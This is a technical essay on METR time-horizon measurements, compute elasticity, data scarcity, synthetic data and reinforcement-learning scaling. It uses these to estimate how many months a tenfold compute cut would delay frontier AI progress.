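Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks for METR. The shortest are single steps of software work. Spotting which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest task takes about 30 hours.

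The researchers timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each AI agent then made about eight attempts at every task, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

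p = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and σ is the same S-curve as in the formula behind the ECI. The fit gives two numbers for each agent. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The main difference from the ECI is that the difficulty of a task comes from timing people, and not from the models' own scores.

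A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish them several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's even chance of success is an average across such tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

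The same curve gives the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length is four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but it has grown at almost the same rate.

### From seven months to 3.6

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. People usually round this to seven months.

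METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The models were the same, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, so the estimated growth between them was faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

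The larger collection was adequate for only a few months. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by early March, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fast recent pace. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the new collection nearly saturated, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

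Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) switched to longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, had already found growth of about 10x a year, compared with roughly 3x before 2024.

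Some of the speed-up may come from using human time to measure difficulty, and not from the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are factors of ten. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, so the best models crossed this range in 2023 and 2024. Their horizons would have risen quickly in those years even if their underlying ability had improved at a constant rate.

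But the flat stretch can't explain what has happened since. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Going from one hour to 27 by November 2026 takes 4.8 doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.4 months, and all of that growth took place above 30 minutes. (The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.)

Progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks. However, converting a compute cut into months requires a doubling time, and these results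 don't include one for tasks that depend on judgment.

### A test with the algorithms held fixed

OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at nearly the same rate. This is weak evidence that compute drove the longer time horizons, because algorithms, data and staff also improved or grew over those years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models within the same family to estimate the effect of compute alone, which it uses to forecast progress under slower compute growth.

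Whitfill and colleagues chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, all trained with much the same data and methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all of them but let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. Within those combinations, the shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (the partial R²).

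The points level off at the top. This may be because Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the extra compute went entirely into a larger network. Frontier developers have probably increased training text and network size more nearly in proportion. To correct for the imbalance in the Llama models, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's loss, then replaced its compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised R² to 0.949.

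The resulting elasticity is about 0.454, so 1 percent more compute lengthens the horizon by a little under half a percent. Some flattening remained after the correction. Letting the elasticity fall as compute grows raised R² to 0.972, though an extra parameter nearly always improves a fit. The Llama 3.1 models also showed diminishing gains on the ECI, but this is hardly independent evidence because the models are the same. Whitfill and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with a constant elasticity but not decisive.

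### What a tenfold cut costs

The conversion takes three steps:

1. A tenfold cut divides the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8.
2. Growing by a factor of 2.8 takes log₂(2.8), or about 1.5, doublings.
3. Multiplying 1.5 doublings by the doubling time gives the delay, which is 10.6 months at seven months per doubling and 5.4 months at 3.6.

How much users would notice the cut depends on the length of their tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of two hours before the cut and an 80 percent horizon one-fifth as long, which makes β about 0.86. The cut reduces the 50 percent horizon to 42 minutes.

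| Length of task | Success before the cut | Success after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 11% |

Using the 80 percent horizon, which doubled every 204 days in the original data, would barely change the delay. The choice of trend affects it much more.

| Trend | Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
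| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 10.3 months |
| METR's 228 tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.5 months |
| METR's 228 tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.4 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 5.4 months |

Comparing actual releases gives similar results without a fitted trend. On METR's 228 tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. Dividing by 2.8 leaves 75 minutes. The first model to pass that level was o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes and came out less than four months before GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and the same division reduces that to 113. This is just below the horizon of o3, which was seven months old by then.

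### Agreement that had to happen

The 10.6 months supports the 10 or 11 months from the standard formula much less than the close match suggests, because Whitfill and colleagues did not measure algorithmic progress separately. They divided the growth of the horizon by the elasticity to get the growth of effective compute, then subtracted the growth of training compute and attributed the remainder to algorithms.

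With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows by 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing by the slope of 0.454 gives 1.14 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, or 13.7x. If training compute grew 4.5x a year, algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining 3.0x. If training compute had grown only 2x, algorithmic progress would account for 6.9x. Effective compute grows 13.7x a year in both cases, so the calculated delay from a tenfold cut is 10.6 months regardless of how fast algorithms improved.

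A more useful check is to compare the remainder with estimates that don't involve time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues get a remainder of 3.5x a year from their own data, which lies between the 2.7x and 3.9x that Ho and colleagues got from text prediction. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x a year, wide enough to include most published estimates. With compute growing 4.5x a year, the low end of that interval implies a delay of 13 months and the high end a delay of five months.

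### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Most critics of the time horizon dispute how long the horizons are, which doesn't affect the delay. If METR overstated every horizon by a factor of 30, the doubling time, the elasticity and the number of months lost would all stay the same. A criticism matters for the conversion only if it implies that this factor changes as models improve or get more compute.

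METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly have answers that a program can check. Ordinary jobs seldom have these features. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but Hong's results give less reason to expect that.

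In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from ECI scores and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Kwa and colleagues had looked for this kind of gap by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. The researchers also tested agents on a few code changes from METR's own projects, which took outside contractors five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A large part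 of the gap between benchmark results and real work may therefore come from whose times METR uses to measure task length, a choice that affects all models about equally.

Naam's other finding would be a bigger problem for the conversion. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that holds up, the doubling time for real work is longer than 3.6 months. The delay would not necessarily be longer, because the elasticity for real work may also be lower. If the doubling time were twice as long and the elasticity half as large, the delay would not change.

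Four months is also a short period, and an 80 percent horizon is easily distorted. One objection to Naam's comparison is that some tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over can't be done, for instance because a file is missing, no model can average more than 80 percent. A model's measured horizon would then hardly move even as its real ability improved.

Another concern is that the measured tasks are concentrated in software. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Different levels don't affect the conversion of a compute cut into lost time, which depends on the trend, and the similar trends are somewhat reassuring. But the fields where horizons can be measured mostly have checkable answers, so the trend could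 differ elsewhere.

### Long tasks and uncertain timings

Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on only five of those. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29 percent of all the tasks, the length is an expert's estimate rather than a measured time. Better data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

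ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change would shift the 5.4-month delay by about two weeks.

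That fits what Kwa and colleagues said about their error bars. If the tasks in the collection happen to be easy, all the models' measured horizons are longer, so the slope of the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it did, those people would have finished sooner than a typical professional, and the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. These errors would not cancel out, so the newest models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

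*How to game the METR plot* raises a different objection, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. The post argues that a new model needs to solve only one more task to stay on the trend, and that developers are training for tasks like these. As a check, it calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy alone.

The objection is partly right. The horizon nearly restates accuracy on a particular set of tasks, and training for those tasks would make it grow faster than general ability. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force accuracy to rise at any particular rate. They accept the exponential growth as an observed fact, though they reject METR's linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length.

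### Is the elasticity out of date?

A great deal of evidence now supports the doubling time, but the elasticity estimate comes from only two families of models, both released in 2024, and neither reasons at length before answering. Many of the models' horizons are also imputed from benchmarks, so Whitfill and colleagues partly measured how benchmark scores respond to compute. However, the slopes were fairly similar across families and benchmarks, which would be surprising if the imputation had produced the relationship by accident.

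The flat stretch on METR's scale may also make the estimated delay too long. GPT-4, the first model to match Llama 3.1 70B on the ECI, has a four-minute horizon, so the larger Llama models probably fall between two and 30 minutes. In that range, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. The same gain lengthens it less for current models, whose horizons are many hours long. This distortion would cancel if both the elasticity and the doubling time were measured on the flat stretch, but the elasticity comes from horizons of minutes and the doubling time from horizons of hours. If the elasticity at current horizons were half as large, a tenfold compute cut would cause a delay of 2.7 months.

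The elasticity could also have risen. With horizons growing tenfold a year, an elasticity of 0.454 would require effective compute to grow about 160x a year. Training compute accounts for 5x of that, which leaves 32x a year for algorithms, data and everything else. This is within Epoch AI's interval of 2x to 50x, but it is three times Epoch's best guess and far above the more cautious estimates. If effective compute is instead still growing by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the elasticity must have risen to about 0.85, perhaps because reinforcement learning makes better use of a larger model. A tenfold cut in compute would then shorten the horizon sevenfold, and the best agents would need ten months to recover, even with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

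## What happens to the conversion when training data run short?

If developers run short of text, extra compute improves a model less, so losing compute also harms it less. When text is very scarce, a tenfold cut in compute hardly changes pretraining loss. But developers can also use compute to make new training data, in which case a cut also leaves them with less data. In late 2026, the largest training runs probably still have enough public text for the usual conversion to roughly hold.

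### How much text is left?

Because the Chinchilla formula splits extra compute about evenly between a larger model and more text, the text should grow roughly with the square root of compute. A hundredfold rise in compute calls for about ten times as much text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text is

D = √(20C/6),

or 18 trillion tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP and nearly 60 trillion at 10²⁷.

The supply grows much more slowly. Web text increases by about 3 percent a year and pretraining compute about fourfold, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). The best-known estimate of when demand will overtake supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which Epoch AI updated in 2024:

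1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each and about four bytes to a token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, that gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
2. Between 10 and 40 percent of this text is good enough to train on.
3. Training on the same text several times makes it worth three to five times as much.

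After these adjustments, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock at around 300 trillion tokens. If past trends continue, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The median year is 2028, when the training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year earlier, at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

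Training runs have not reached either figure. OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times numbers cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in just over a year and 5 × 10²⁸ in about two and a half.

Good text on specialized subjects is already scarce enough for developers to pay for it. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data built with experts' help, tripled its valuation in a year to more than $3.5 billion. AI companies are also buying used books in orders of up to a million, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (钛媒体). Some languages have much less text than English. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, which would be under 7 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens, before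 any filtering.

### What repetition costs

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out how well this works. In one comparison, a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. With more passes, the value of each repeat decays. Their formula for effective data is

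D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats after the first pass.
- R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. The best fit is about 15.4.

The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction, about 94 percent, of the one before. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, and 16 passes are worth 10.6. However many times developers repeat the text, its total value never exceeds 16.4 times that of a single pass. Extra parameters also lose value once a model is too large for its text, and they lose it faster than repeated text does. Muennighoff and colleagues discount the extra parameters with a formula of the same form and a constant of 5.3.

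### A tenfold cut with ample and with scarce text

Putting both discounts into the Chinchilla formula gives

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353,

where N′ is the effective number of parameters. Suppose a developer with 10²⁷ FLOP loses nine-tenths of it, and chooses the best model size and number of passes both before and after the cut.

| Unique text (tokens) | Loss at 10²⁷ FLOP | Loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | Rise above the floor | Cut that would do the same damage with ample text |
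|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 trillion or more | 1.911 | 1.932 | 50% | 10x |
| 5.7 trillion | 1.918 | 1.934 | 33% | 5x |
| 1.8 trillion | 1.933 | 1.942 | 14% | 2x |
| 0.57 trillion | 1.964 | 1.965 | 1% | 1.06x |

With 5.7 trillion tokens, the developer makes about 14 passes over the text before the cut and four after it, so the cut mostly removes repeats that had already lost much of their value. With 0.57 trillion tokens, the last tenfold increase in compute had almost no benefit.

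The delay depends on what else is improving. If better data and methods keep lowering loss at the old pace, equivalent to 1.18 orders of magnitude of compute a year, the developer recovers in ten months in the first row, seven in the second, three in the third and about a week in the last. If nothing improves except compute, which grows fivefold a year, the delay is 17 months in every row, even the last, where the developer would barely notice the damage.

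Villalobos and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 200 trillion tokens of public web text are good enough to use. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs nearly 60 trillion tokens, or about 130 trillion with five times the usual tokens per parameter. That puts today's frontier close to the first row of the table. A developer who filtered the web strictly enough to keep only a few trillion tokens would be nearer the second row. Seven to ten months of lost time is therefore a reasonable range for a developer who cannot make more text.

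A tenfold cut in compute also eases the data shortage, because developers then need only about a third as much text. The cut doesn't shrink the supply of text, and developers can keep adding to it by buying books and hiring experts.

### Do larger models gain less from repetition?

The models in the table's first row have about 3 trillion parameters before the cut, more than 300 times as many as the largest model Muennighoff and colleagues trained. Three papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that the Muennighoff formula holds for models that large.

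Muennighoff and colleagues left most runs in which extra passes made the model worse out of their fit, so their formula has loss levelling off but never rising. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead add a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In its simplest form the penalty is

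P · R · N/U,

where P is a constant, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. To test this, they asked each formula how best to spend 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on 500 million tokens, then trained the recommended models. The older formula called for a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. A fuller version of the new one called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and reached a loss about 0.09 nats lower.

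In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla formula can't express this, because it adds the effects of model size and text together, so having less text hurts every model equally. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) estimated the value of a repeated token relative to a new one and found that it falls as models grow. They recommend four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about the usual amount of text, and fewer for larger models. This is also an extrapolation, from models of at most 600 million parameters.

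If these results hold at the frontier, repeating data stops helping sooner than the table assumes, and a developer short of text would lose even less from a compute cut. The loss could not fall below zero, because a developer could stop making extra passes over the data if they made the model worse.

But better training methods can keep repeated data useful for longer. Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's parameters towards zero, makes it harder for the model to memorize the data. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay removed about 70 percent of the overfitting penalty.

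### How much data can compute replace?

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model one could train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary methods, adding passes or parameters eventually made the models worse, and the best loss they could reach was about 3.75 nats. Raising weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual level fixed this. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, following

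L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. Under this formula, shrinking the model from 14 billion parameters to 1.4 billion raises loss by only 0.03 nats, but shrinking it tenfold again raises loss by 0.34. So even with fixed text, the cost of a cut depends heavily on how much compute the developer had to spare.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that loss would fall to 3.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. Ordinary methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best combination they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what ordinary methods would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. With their settings, training the five takes roughly 10,000 times the compute that the 20-to-1 rule would assign to 200 million tokens. If new text were available,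 that much extra compute would normally be used to train on 100 times as much text.

### Using compute to write new text

A method that takes less compute is to have a language model rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute this takes. Rewriting takes about four operations per token for each parameter of the rewriting model, compared with six per parameter for training. If the rewriting model is the same size as the model being trained, training on a rewritten token takes two-thirds more compute than training on an existing one.

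In their experiment with scarce text, they trained a model on 5 billion tokens, used a small number of examples from a stronger model to teach it to rewrite documents, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The mixture beat the best result from the originals alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Little of the gain can have come from outside knowledge, since the rewriter had learned almost entirely from the same 5 billion tokens.

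The best share of rewrites rose with compute. For the largest model, it was 13 percent when the compute budget was enough for three passes over the original text, and 71 percent when it was enough for 24. Under the paper's compute formula, these shares correspond to about 2 billion rewritten tokens at the lower budget and 58 billion at the higher one. An eightfold compute cut would therefore reduce the amount of rewritten text about 30-fold.

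It is less clear whether rewriting helps much larger models. Qin and colleagues project that it stops working at around 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 32 percent rewrites, and it predicted text clearly better than one trained on originals alone (0.983 bits per byte against 1.061). But original text was plentiful in that experiment, and the rewriter had used ten times as much compute and had been trained on better code and mathematics. Some of the improvement was probably knowledge passed on by the rewriter, and frontier developers can't rely on a stronger model to do their rewriting.

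Developers may get more out of a fixed collection of text by generating new text from it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that such generated text was worth 5.2 times as many unique tokens as simple repetition. Careless use can cause model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose rare material and drift towards the average. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing generated text with real text. Developers who collect new web pages run some of this risk anyway, because more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship, according to Pew research cited in The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026).

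### When a cut removes data too

Compute can also produce data through practice on tasks with checkable answers, as in reinforcement learning. In every such case the amount of usable data depends on compute, so the earlier table understates the damage from a cut. For example, the developer with 1.8 trillion unique tokens might have used compute to produce some or all of that text.

| What the tenfold cut does to usable text | Rise in loss above the floor |
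|---|---|
| No change | 14% |
| Halves it | 32% |
| Divides it by 3.2 | 50% |
| Divides it by 10 | 123% |

The third row has the same 50 percent rise as a cut with ample text. In that row, usable text grows with the square root of compute, which is the rate the Chinchilla formula requires. The shortage is therefore equally severe before and after the cut, so the usual conversion works again. If usable text grows faster than that, a cut does more damage than the usual conversion implies.

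A developer who still has plenty of human text is unlikely to be near the last row, because a compute cut doesn't reduce the supply of that text. Mathematics and programming are the most likely exceptions, because a program can check generated answers and discard the wrong ones. Villalobos and colleagues considered generated data most promising in such fields, and Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewrites rose fastest for the same two subjects.

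Text that developers generated before the cut also stays on their disks. A developer who expected a cut could generate a large stock in advance, then use it to train several models. On the first day of the cut, developers would have as much usable text as before, and the shortfall would grow only as they went without text they would otherwise have generated. The damage from lost data therefore depends on how long the cut lasts, as with a rate slowdown.

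## Does compute spent on reinforcement learning and on running models follow the same curve?

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both raise test scores along S-curves, but reinforcement learning seems to need far more compute than pretraining for the same gain. A tenfold cut in compute sets back a developer who already uses a lot of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning by about 11 months, close to the usual figure. Longer reasoning can make up for a weaker model, but a developer with a tenth of the chips could do this for only about one task in 300.

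### Three ways to spend compute

Developers now use compute to make frontier models more capable in three ways: they pretrain the model, train it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and use more compute to run the finished model (inference compute) so it can reason for longer or make many attempts in parallel. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes separate scaling results for all three.

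Total training FLOP no longer determines a model's ability. Two models with the same total can differ because one had more reinforcement learning, and a single model can get very different scores depending on how long it runs.

Reinforcement learning at first used much less compute than pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1, it used 3.75 percent as much, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer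 1.5 than was used to pretrain the underlying model.

These shares depend on whether we count operations or chip time. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed and pretraining at 15 to 35 percent, so reinforcement learning takes roughly twice as much chip time for the same number of operations.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how reinforcement learning scales. They fitted

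R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

- R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.
- R₀ is the share it solved at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the share it would solve with unlimited reinforcement learning.
- C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling was 0.645 and B was about 1.7. In shorter runs with smaller batches of problems, the same recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, and three repeats suggested an error margin of 0.02.

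With B at 1.7, the damage from a tenfold cut depends on how close the developer was to the ceiling.

| Reinforcement-learning compute before the cut | Share of the possible gain before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × C_mid | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 10 × C_mid | 98% | 50% |
| 3.2 × C_mid | 88% | 12% |
| C_mid | 50% | 2% |

The ceiling is specific to the model, the method and the set of problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. If a compute cut forces a developer to pretrain a smaller model, the ceiling will probably be lower, and extra reinforcement learning may not make up the difference.

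Some companies have not reported a ceiling. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute over thousands of training steps, and Meta found a similar pattern for Muse Spark. But these results could come from the middle of an S-curve, in which case scores would level off with more compute.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two training runs and could hardly tell which fitted better. When they continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

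The S-curve has worked in at least one quite different setting. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits it to a system that proves theorems and practices on problems it generates itself. Randomly leaving out half the data changed the estimated ceiling by only 1.1 percent.

### Better pretraining helps reinforcement learning

Pretraining and reinforcement learning don't simply add up. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both stages in chess, where small models can already play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two stages. Their results fit

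R = f(L) + g(N, D) · log₁₀(C/C_ref),

where L is pretraining loss, C is reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that reference amount. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and it rises with the model's size N and especially with its pretraining data D.

After a cut to pretraining, a model therefore starts reinforcement learning from a worse position and also improves more slowly. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, although they varied only the amount of pretraining in that test.

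In small chess models, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose modestly with the total budget, from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter one. If frontier language models behave the same way, which is far from certain, a developer with fewer chips should move some compute back to pretraining.

### How much reinforcement learning equals a longer run?

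In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the gains from spending more compute on reinforcement learning and on running models. It used two charts OpenAI had published of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Running the model with 100 times more compute raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At the slower rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

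Other OpenAI results fit this ratio. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. For pretraining, Ord cites estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Combining these ratios gives the following equivalents:

| Pretraining compute | Inference compute | Reinforcement-learning compute |
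|---|---|---|
| 10x | 32x | 1,000x |
| 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

Ord's explanation is that predicting text gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it only a right-or-wrong signal at the end of a long answer. Reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000. That figure comes from a few points on charts with unnumbered horizontal axes, and better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, an older one.

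The ratio also can't hold for every task. If it did, a model with a ten-thousandth of the reinforcement learning could match the fully trained one by reasoning 100 times longer. But models learn to use long reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI points out that this training lets them do some tasks they couldn't do without it, however long they ran.

The 2026 results support the general shape of Ord's curves but don't settle the ratio. Meta, for example, measured reinforcement learning in training steps, which can't be converted to FLOP without knowing how much compute each step used.

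### Was the fast progress since 2024 a one-time boost?

When reinforcement learning used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a developer could increase it tenfold and raise total training compute by only 9 percent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total, and that they could not afford to do this again. If this scaling caused the fast progress since 2024, progress should slow as further increases in reinforcement learning require much more total compute.

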